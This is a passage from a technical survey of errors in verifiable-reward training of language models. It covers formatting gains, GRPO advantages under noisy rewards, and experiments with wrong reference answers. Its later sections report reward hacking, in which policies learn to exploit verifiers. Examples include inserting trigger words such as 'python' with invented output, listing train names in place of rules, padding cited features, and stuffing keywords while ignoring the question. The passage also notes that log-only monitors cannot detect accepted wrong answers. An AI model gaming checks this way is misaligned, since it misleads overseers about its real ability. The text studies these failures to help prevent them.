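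Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also tested the argument about model strength by training two checkpoints (saved versions) of one OLMo2 model on identical responses with identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training, the other from shortly after the start of a later stage with more selective data. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. The number of wrong responses rewarded by chance was the same for both, so the difference must come from the model being trained.

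These results also qualify the claim that random rewards don't work on OLMo2. The gains varied widely, however. In one run, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0% using the earlier checkpoint's responses, while the mean gain in that condition was only 4.5 points. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise links the conflicting findings to how well a model already suits the task.

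Several of these explanations can be true at once. Contamination probably inflated the MATH-500 results, and clipping may have helped the model use an effective approach more consistently.

### How much can formatting account for?

The parse rate under Qwen's default prompt gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain could come from better formatting. Shao and colleagues' grader could parse 78.9% of the untrained model's responses. If training had raised that to 100% and accuracy among parsed answers had stayed at 62.6%, the score would have risen by 13.2 points. This is 62% of the gain from random rewards and 45% of the gain from correct rewards.

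Better formatting could have added at most 21.1 points, bringing the score to 70.5%, and only if every unparsed response had contained a correct answer. Training with correct rewards raised the score to 78.5%, so at least eight points must have come from something else, provided that the grader compared the parsed answers correctly. Formatting probably contributed well under 21.1 points, because some unparsed responses may have contained no answer. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and a reward for avoiding repetition also raised their scores.

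The format-only run gained 13.8 points, close to the estimated 13.2, but the match is probably a coincidence because the run changed more than the format. By step 150 the model was writing code in 93% of its responses and scored 71.4%, but its score fell to about 63% by step 300. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses with a box and no Python, the gain disappeared. Boxes alone seem to have done little, although the ban on Python also removed the model's most accurate method and could have cancelled a real formatting gain.

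Two other papers on unusual rewards checked for the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), another of the seven that Chandak and colleagues criticised, acknowledges that "format fixing contributes a lot" to its gains. The model's test accuracy closely followed the number of boxed answers. But on MATH-500 and two other benchmarks, accuracy kept rising after most responses had a boxed answer, which formatting can't easily explain.

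*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models for being confident in their answers and found that this generally beat rewarding format alone. The paper concludes that the models were really learning to reason. The comparison suggests that the gains didn't come from formatting alone, but it can't rule out that training brought out a habit the models already had, as with Python.

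Another result from Mao and colleagues hints that format matters. They replaced their training questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve, and gave random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after four hash signs, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real questions. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction names the subject, asks for reasoning and sets the answer format, so this comparison doesn't show which part made the difference.

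### Separating the two causes

The most direct control is to regrade saved responses from both checkpoints with the same lenient grader. In the invented example at the start of this section, a grader that found every answer would have given scores of 68% before training and at least 78.4% after, instead of 56% and 78.4%. The token limit must also be high enough for both checkpoints to finish their responses. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that reached a 512-token limit before writing its boxed answer. A fallback regex then extracted a number from the middle of the working, which made the model look broken. With a longer limit, strict extraction from boxes and the same script for both checkpoints, the trained model scored 90.5% and the base model 89.5%, a difference the paper treats as noise.

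A second control is to give the base model a few worked examples in the required format. Chandak and colleagues consider this a minimum standard, since a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat a prompt that requires no training. They concede that comparing a trained model without examples to a base model with them isn't entirely fair. Examples can also improve reasoning, so a gain that disappears under this control may have come from better formatting or from abilities that the examples also brought out.

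Researchers can also train a copy of the model with a reward for format alone and compare it with the main run. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, subtracting the format-only gain from the gain with correct rewards leaves 15.3 points at step 300. But the format-only run scored eight points higher at step 150 than at step 300, so the result depends heavily on when training stops. The subtraction also removes the effect of the extra Python code, which isn't formatting. Reporting the parse rate of both runs at several steps would show how much of the difference could come from format.

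Finally, evaluators can test the model with an answer format that training never rewarded. If the model learned only to box its answers, its advantage over the base model should shrink when the prompt specifies a line beginning "Answer:" and the parser looks for that line. The format must also differ from the base model's usual style, or the test will favour the base model. The trained model may still box its answers, and a strict parser would then miss correct ones and hide a real improvement, so this test also needs a lenient grader.

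## What happens to training when the match becomes the reward?

In RLVR, the model is trained on the verifier's verdicts, so errors in them can change what the model learns as well as distort its score. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop of four steps. The policy, the model being trained, writes several responses to one question. The verifier gives each response a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The training program compares each reward with the others in the group, then adjusts the policy to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

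GRPO, the training method described in the previous section, makes the comparison by calculating an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The further an advantage is from zero, the stronger the push towards or away from that response. When all the rewards in a group are the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

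With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages depend only on *q*, the share of responses that the verifier accepts. Accepted responses get √((1 − *q*)/*q*) and rejected ones get −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The table shows how errors change the advantages in a group of eight.

| Group of eight responses | Correct, accepted | Correct, missed | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, no errors | +1.00 | – | −1.00 | – |
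| 4 correct, 2 of them missed | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | – |
| 4 correct, all missed | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 correct, all missed, and 1 wrong response accepted | – | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 correct, 1 of them missed | +0.38 | −2.65 | – | – |

In the second row, the two missed responses get the same negative push as the four wrong ones. The policy still learns to answer correctly, because the accepted pair gets a stronger positive push, but it also learns whatever separates the accepted pair from the missed pair. If the accepted responses put their answers in a box and the missed ones didn't, the policy learns to use boxes. This is one way the formatting gains in the previous section can arise. If the missed responses gave an angle as 45° where the reference answer was π/4, training discourages answers in degrees.

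A single false positive does the most damage when the verifier accepts nothing else. In the fourth row, the wrong response gets +2.65, more than any correct response gets in the error-free group. This is most likely on hard questions, where the policy writes few correct responses. A missed match does the most damage on easy questions. In the last row, the policy had nothing left to learn, but one correct response gets −2.65 because the parser failed to match it.

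### The gap between right and wrong

A correct response gets a reward of 1 unless the verifier misses it, so its expected reward is 1 − FNR. A wrong response gets a reward only through a false positive, so its expected reward is the FPR. The difference between them is

*J* = 1 − FPR − FNR.

Statisticians call this Youden's index, or *J*. It is also the denominator in the formula for correcting recorded accuracy. The parser in the first section, with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 2%, has a *J* of 0.88. A coin toss has a *J* of 0, and a verifier that accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones has a negative *J*.

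GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong responses by *J*/σ. In the second row of the table, *J* is 0.5 and σ is 0.433, which gives a gap of 1.15, compared with 2 without errors.

Rad and colleagues use this gap to predict how training proceeds. Let *p* be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of their theory, it changes at the rate

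d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η depends on the size of the training steps. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction. If *J* is above zero, *p* falls towards zero and the policy learns. If *J* is zero, *p* doesn't change on average. If *J* is negative, *p* rises towards 1 and training destroys whatever ability the policy had.

The theory therefore predicts that matching errors slow training without changing its final result, as long as *J* is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a *J* of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. Their equations also imply that missed matches slow training more towards the end. With no missed matches, the policy's remaining errors eventually shrink with the inverse square of training time, so halving them takes about 1.4 times the total training. With a constant FNR above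 zero, halving them takes twice the total training.

To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, using unit tests (short programs that check the output of code) as the verifier. They changed each response's reward at random, independently of the others. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. Each row below is an average over five runs.

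| *J* | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The model's ability changed in the predicted direction, and even a slightly negative *J* almost eliminated it. The experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would have caught up, because every run stopped after two passes through the data. The run with a *J* of 0.7 was then 2.2 points behind, so anyone with a training budget fixed at that length would have ended up with a weaker model.

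The two runs with a *J* of 0.3 also ended at different levels. At the start, the verifier with a 70% FPR would have accepted about 74 of every 100 responses, 61 of them wrong. The verifier with a 70% FNR would have accepted only about four, all of them correct. Accepting so few responses makes σ smaller and *J*/σ larger. Missed matches can therefore do less harm than false positives early in training, even though, according to the theory, they slow training more at the end.

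The prediction that errors leave the final result unchanged also depends on the training setup. Many training programs use a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. With this penalty, the theory predicts that training will settle at an accuracy that depends on *J*, so errors both delay the final result and lower it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which independent random errors lowered the final result by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study also left out GRPO's clipping, and a short test suggested that the omission caused some of the drop.

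### Three kinds of artificial noise

Other experiments with deliberate errors seem to contradict one another, but they did not all add the same kind of noise. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) concluded that strong models tolerate a great deal of noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) argued that such findings are wrong.

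| Study | Type of noise | Amount | Cost compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Reverses every reward for a question | 40% of questions | 3.8 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | Reverses every reward for a question | 10% of groups | 0.9 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Reverses the reward of single responses | 10% of responses | 3.6 |
| Zhu and Kang | Replaces the reference answer with one of the model's own wrong answers | 100% of questions | 9.0 |

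Lv and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, with four responses to each question. PPO is an older method that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing responses within a group. When they reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with no rewards reversed. Training failed when they reversed the rewards on 50% of questions, because the rewards then carried no information.

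The starting score of 5% makes the noisy run look better than it was. The same base model scored 64.6% on MATH-500 in the standardised evaluation described in the previous section, so most of the rise from 5% probably came from formatting or differences between prompts. If 64.6% is closer to the model's real starting ability, clean training added about 11 points, and the noise removed roughly a third of that gain.

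Reversing 30% of rewards gives a *J* of 0.4, which should only slow training, but another model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell to a score of zero on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning ability. Wu and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B did not improve meaningfully in mathematics when trained with poor rewards. A Qwen model's tolerance of noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that other models will tolerate them.

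### Why whole groups are safer to reverse

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using GRPO with 16 responses per problem. The reward was the fraction of three unit tests that a program passed. They added new random errors each time a problem came up, and always evaluated the trained model with the correct tests.

Reversing all the rewards in a group did little harm until the noise rate was fairly high. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the validation score was within one point of the clean result of 89.0% at noise rates up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. The peak score fell by 8 points at 40% noise and by 30 points at 50%. These are averages of three to six runs on only 90 validation problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

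The GRPO formula explains why reversing a whole group does so little damage. If every reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, the standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign. When this happens to a share *x* of groups, the average advantage is (1 − *x*) − *x* = 1 − 2*x* times its clean value. With 10% of groups reversed, the average advantage keeps its sign and 80% of its size. Groups whose responses all got the same reward are unaffected, because their advantages are zero before and after the reversal.

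Reversing the rewards of single responses can create differences between responses that should score the same. Suppose all 16 responses to a problem are correct. If each reward has a 10% chance of being reversed, there is an 81% chance that at least one changes, and training then pushes the policy away from a correct response. These pushes average out over many groups, but they make each update less reliable. This could explain why the same noise rate did about four times as much harm in Plesner and colleagues' test, though they ran this condition only twice. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. They argued that errors in single responses would slow training but have minimal effect on the final result, so they did not test them.

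Even at 50% noise, Qwen3 8B's average peak score was 59.9%, up from a starting score of 48.7%. The noise made the test results uninformative but didn't affect another part of the reward, the 0.25 penalty for responses without a properly marked block of code. The model could therefore still learn the format, which raised its score.

Plesner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they trained Qwen3 8B on 250 science questions from GPQA, using regex patterns to extract the chosen option letter for the reward. The best score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with rewards reversed for 30% of groups. With one run per condition, the 0.3-point difference means little, but the model still improved with the noisy rewards.

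### Wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang object that random reversals don't resemble the errors of a rule-based verifier, which always gives the same text the same verdict. They studied errors in the reference answers instead. They started with mathematics problems whose reference answers Shao and colleagues had replaced with wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and then trained that same model on those problems.

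Zhu and Kang read 20 of these "wrong" answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original reference listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. After a fuller check with GPT-5 models, they removed 16.4% of the data. Because the parser had missed correct answers, the experiment made wrong labels look less harmful than they were.

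A model trained with only wrong reference answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct answers, and did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting something in a box. The average drop in score across benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

Calculating *J* for each question shows how this noise differs from random reversals. When the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct response, so the FNR is 100%. It also accepts every response that gives the same wrong answer as the reference. If 30% of the wrong responses match it, the FPR is 30% and *J* is −0.3. More training on that question reinforces the mistake, whereas random errors tend to cancel out when a question is repeated.

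Yet the model didn't collapse, unlike in Rad and colleagues' experiment with a negative *J*. With one attempt per question, it still scored higher than the untrained model. This may be because each training question rewarded a different mistake, which was of little use on new questions, while the habit of giving a boxed answer carried over to all of them. With several attempts, however, the trained model solved up to 6.1% fewer questions than the untrained one.

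Random reference answers did more harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers, the model ended up worse than before training. Hardly any response would match such a number, so most groups would give no training signal. A response that matched by luck would usually be the only match in its group, which in a group of 16 would give it an advantage of +3.87.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a method similar to Zhu and Kang's but focused more on what the models still learned. It sampled 96 responses to each selected question and made the most common wrong answer the new reference. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost all the references were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new questions, which suggests that they had memorized the wrong answers. The Qwen result is compatible with Zhu and Kang's, because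 a model can improve on its starting point and still fall well short of one trained on correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi also attribute most of the disagreement between these studies to the type of noise. Random reversals, wrong references and parser errors need separate tests, because they can have very different effects at the same overall error rate. An ordinary missed match falls between the two artificial kinds of noise, random reversals and wrong references. Like a wrong reference, it can recur whenever the question comes up. But a parser that can't read an interval will usually reject wrong intervals too, so its *J* on that question is about zero and the policy learns nothing from it, including mistakes.

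Zhu and Kang regard verifier errors as engineering problems that developers can often fix, and wrong references as more persistent. Their test on database queries supports the second point. They corrected 372 of 600 human-written training examples, and five models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

### What do real missed matches cost?

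The most direct evidence of how missed matches affect training comes from *TinyV*, in which Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of some 226,000 rejected responses had correct answers. They also trained models with the rule-based verifier alone and with a small language model added to give a second verdict on each response the verifier rejected. The missed matches slowed early learning and lowered final accuracy, which according to Gupta and Joshi was 51.82% with the rule-based verifier alone and 54.46% with the added model.

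The loss is small compared with the 38.5%, but the verifier's false negative rate was probably nearer 10%. The comparison may also understate the harm from missed matches, because the second model could accept wrong answers as well as recover correct ones, and a repair without errors might have produced a larger gain. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues did not report the second model's false positive rate.

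Parser errors tend to affect several responses to the same question, so random noise with the same average error rate would be a poor model of these losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a second paper by Xin, which measured the correlation of verifier errors within groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5 models. The intraclass correlation was 0.53, where 0 means that errors affect each response independently and 1 means that they affect all the responses in a group or none. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

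When parser errors cluster by question, the parser is more likely to miss every correct response in a group. Suppose that a parser misses 10% of correct responses overall, and that four of the eight responses in a group are correct. If the errors are independent, the parser misses all four in one group in 10,000. If it always misses either all four or none, it misses all four in one group in ten. With a correlation of 0.53, the beta-binomial, a standard model for clustered errors, gives about one group in 30. Groups in which every correct response is missed provide no useful signal, and if the verifier accepts a single wrong response, they push the policy towards it. Sampling more responses to the same question helps less than it would with independent errors, because the parser is likely to miss the new correct responses too.

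Missed matches do less harm when the policy can avoid them by changing how it writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic with a verifier that rejected correct answers containing `\[`, a common marker for displayed formulas. The models stopped using the marker and eventually earned about as much true reward as with a perfect verifier. Moderate random noise also delayed learning without changing the final result much. A policy can't avoid missed matches this way if the parser has no rule for the kind of answer the question requires. Every correct response then fails, and the group contains no example of a format that works.

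Real false positives don't always lower accuracy either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak unit tests that accepted some faulty programs with training on a stronger set. The weak tests raised the recorded reward by 8.37 points, but Gupta and Joshi report a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. Judging by the recorded reward alone would therefore have overestimated the model's progress by about eight points. The weak tests still accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones, so *J* was positive and the theory predicts that wrong programs won't become more common. Even so, nearly half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks. The results can be much worse when a policy learns to trigger false positives, as Egashira and colleagues found with a verifier that accepted any response containing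 a particular word.

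## When does a model learn to exploit the parser?

A policy can learn to cause a false positive only if the error depends on something in the response. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses at random. The accepted responses have nothing in common, so the policy can't learn to write more of them, and the false positive rate (FPR) stays at 20%. Now suppose the verifier accepts any response that contains a certain word, and 2% of the policy's wrong responses contain it. Those responses earn a reward, so training makes the word more common. If it spreads to 90% of wrong responses, the FPR rises from 2% to 90%, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

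As a model learns to exploit the parser, recorded reward can rise while accuracy falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every correct response. If it accepts a share *A* of all responses, and a share *h* of those are wrong, the policy's true accuracy is *A* × (1 − *h*). With *A* at 50% and *h* at 20%, accuracy is 40%. If training raises *A* to 60% and *h* to 40%, accuracy falls to 36%.

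Their equation for the change in *h* has two parts:

rate of change of log(*h*/(1 − *h*)) = *A*(1 − *A*) × (*L* + *h* × *D*).

*D* measures how much the parameter changes that favour accepted errors differ from those that favour correct responses, and it is never negative. It is multiplied by *h* because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. *L* measures how much changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses, and it is negative when they do the opposite. A negative *L* can outweigh the *D* term while *h* is small, but the same errors may take over if they start out common. In a simulation of one-step choices, accuracy rose when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout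 when 50% were.

The training log doesn't show whether *h* is rising. It contains the prompts, responses and rewards, and the verifier gives every response it accepts the same reward, whether or not the response is correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only this log can tell whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, but someone who works out the answers independently can.

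Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The exploit was easy to find because wrong answers that the verifier would accept made up 30% of the examples the model learned from before reinforcement learning, and every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify an exploit the model has already learned, but not that a model would discover one by itself.

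### Planting errors in a perfect grader

Egashira and colleagues tested which grading errors a policy exploits, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always grade correctly. They added one error at a time to this grader and trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each step used four responses to each of 64 new problems. The table gives the models' accuracy on 500 further problems, on which they scored 20.6% and 16.2%, respectively, before training.

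| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct responses that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct responses without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
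| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The format-based missed matches only delayed learning, except that OLMo3-7B ended nine points below the clean result when the verifier required `\[`.

A far more severe version of this error also caused only a delay. The verifier rejected every correct response that a language-detection program classified as English, which at first meant almost all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the program misclassify its text. These insertions earned a reward only when the answer was also correct, so training still encouraged the policy to learn arithmetic.

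Accepting any answer within 10% of the correct sum did lasting damage. Estimating a sum that closely is much easier than calculating it exactly, and by about step 50 the false positive rate was close to 1. Almost every response then earned a reward, so most groups gave no training signal and learning stalled. Accuracy didn't collapse, because getting close to the answer doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

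Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted near answers only above the right answer or only below it. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. This is probably because the exact answer is in the middle of a two-sided range, so aiming for it is the safest choice. With a one-sided range, the safest target is a number slightly too high or too low.

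A 10% tolerance is much looser than graders normally use, but a far smaller one caused trouble in a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Training collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 1 in 10,000, where accuracy levelled off. The cascade in Xin's audit also uses a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000. If the right answer is 79.637, that tolerance accepts 14 wrong answers with three decimal places.

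The two trigger words had different effects because the models exploited them differently. They exploited "Certainly" by opening with the word and then calculating more or less as usual. They exploited "python" by writing Python code and making up its output, since they couldn't run it. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the made-up output was about −33. Training made the models do this more often and work through problems properly less often.

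Giving the models several attempts at each problem shows whether they lost the ability to solve it or only became less reliable. After training with "Certainly", Qwen solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, nearly the same as after clean training (91.0%). After training with "python", it solved only 4.0%.

The effect of rewarding a habit, such as writing code, depends on whether the habit tends to accompany correct answers in that model and on that task. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often when it wrote code than when it didn't.

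### Predicting which triggers do harm

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage,

*C*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *A*(*yᵢ*),

where *y₁* to *yₙ* are the responses that contain the trigger *t*, and *A* is the advantage each would get from a perfect grader. Suppose half the responses in every group are correct, so that correct responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in seven correct responses and three wrong ones then has a conditional advantage of (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4.

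To test the measure, they trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
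| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working, and accuracy levelled off once the verifier accepted nearly everything. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the model kept repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. Rarer such phrases tended to die out, and training went almost as well as with a perfect grader.

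A harmful phrase can disappear partly because it adds less to the average reward as the policy becomes more accurate. A response with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while a response without it gets 1 only if it is correct. When the policy is right 20% of the time, using the phrase raises the average reward by 0.8. If accuracy reaches 90% before the phrase becomes common, the gain is only 0.1.

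The same reasoning fits a test where the verifier accepted "python" responses only some of the time. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. When it worked half the time, the models stopped exploiting it. A policy that is right more than half the time without the trigger earns less by relying on it.

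Error rates measured before training would not have predicted these results. The verifier that accepted "reason step by" started with a false positive rate of roughly 13% and no missed matches, giving a *J* of about 0.87. If its errors had been random, they would have delayed learning only slightly.

Conditional advantage is a better guide, but measuring it requires true rewards for a sample of responses and a correct guess about the trigger. The test also covered only phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses, so even the "rare" ones appeared in about one response in twenty. A policy may never learn to exploit a trigger that it hardly ever writes. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the verifier had been perfect.

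### Can occasional perfect grading help?

Perfect grading is often too expensive to use on every response, so Egashira and colleagues tried using it on only some training steps. Where an error had caused a plateau, perfectly grading one step in ten reduced the plateau to a delay. With "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required perfect grading on every second step.

The models usually kept the exploit even when their accuracy recovered. They learned to combine the trigger with correct working, and the false positive rate on the faulty steps still rose to 1. Those steps then gave every response the same reward, so nearly all the useful signal came from the perfectly graded steps. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the policy was still exploiting the verifier.

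These results come from one arithmetic task with deliberate verifier errors. The main pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses held across three repeated runs and in the larger OLMo3-32B, but real verifiers can have several faults that interact. In one test that combined two faults, rejecting English led Qwen to answer in Chinese, which kept it from exploiting "Certainly", while OLMo collapsed completely.

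### Rules that check only part of the task

Models can exploit some verifiers because these check a consequence of the right answer instead of the answer itself. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule that separated the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the verifier ran each rule and checked whether it labelled the given trains correctly. A response that just listed the eastbound trains by name therefore passed.

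Helff and colleagues caught such lists by renaming the trains and cars and running the same response again, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. On the 250 hardest tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano passed with a list or something similar 184 times and found a real rule 3% of the time. The larger GPT-5 used this shortcut on four of all 1,000 tasks. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and more than 80 times at high. Some responses looked like rules but just listed individual cars by name.

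GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models never used the shortcut, and Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR. The comparison is only suggestive, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR didn't use the shortcut either.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, one with the original verifier and one with the verifier that renamed the objects. With the original verifier, recorded reward and reward under renaming rose together until about step 250. Recorded reward then kept rising while reward under renaming stalled, and by step 500 they differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained with renaming showed almost no gap. Each condition had only one run, and the verifier tested logic programs rather than text patterns. Still, the model found this shortcut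 without anyone rewarding an arbitrary word.

A verifier that checks only whether the right items are present is similarly exploitable, because a model can list everything. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request. A program extracted which of ten features each explanation cited. One verifier checked whether those features were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones.

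In two runs with this verifier, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. In the first run, the verifier's average score on new rules reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact verifier raised the true score to an average of 0.871. A scorer that accepts any output containing the reference answer has much the same weakness.

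The size of the damage is uncertain. Compared with the exact verifier, the flawed one lowered the true score by an average of 0.218 in the original runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten repeat runs with different software and training settings. Random errors could be as harmful as padding. When the extraction program misread each feature with 15% probability, the original model's true score ended at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another. At that rate, about 80% of explanations with ten features have at least one feature misread.

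### Instructions checked by string matching

Training on instructions that a program can check, such as word counts or required keywords, gives more direct evidence about text patterns. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used such checks in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* both to build the IFBench benchmark and to train models. Training raised one Tülu 3 model's IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges responses to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

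In one extreme case, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted sections. The response repeated the keywords in bold over and over and didn't attempt the problem. The checks never covered whether the response answered the question, so this can happen even when the pattern matching works perfectly.

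*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After training, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a rule such as never using a word twice would make almost any answer worse. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraints before training, and the constraints themselves can't easily explain that decline.

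Released models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR. In every pair, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. OLMo 3's training included other tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the string checks. In a separate test, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its response and wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". It got full credit for the constraint but a quality rating of 2.00, compared with 9.33 when it answered the same request without the constraint.

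The obvious fixes have drawbacks. In Yoon and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-1.7B, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00% when the KL penalty was strong enough to preserve quality. They also tried a bonus for responses to which the original model assigned a high probability given the request alone. The policy exploited this bonus too by writing long, repetitive text, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

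Giving the bonus only within a middle range of likelihood worked better. Across the five set-ups, quality stayed at 4.59 and constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64%, a gain less than half as large as that from string checks alone. Pyatkin and colleagues instead added a model that scored the quality of each response. This restored the AlpacaEval score to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30%. Some of the gain lost under both methods may have come from responses that satisfied the checks without being useful, like the bold keywords.

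### Have policies exploited answer extraction itself?

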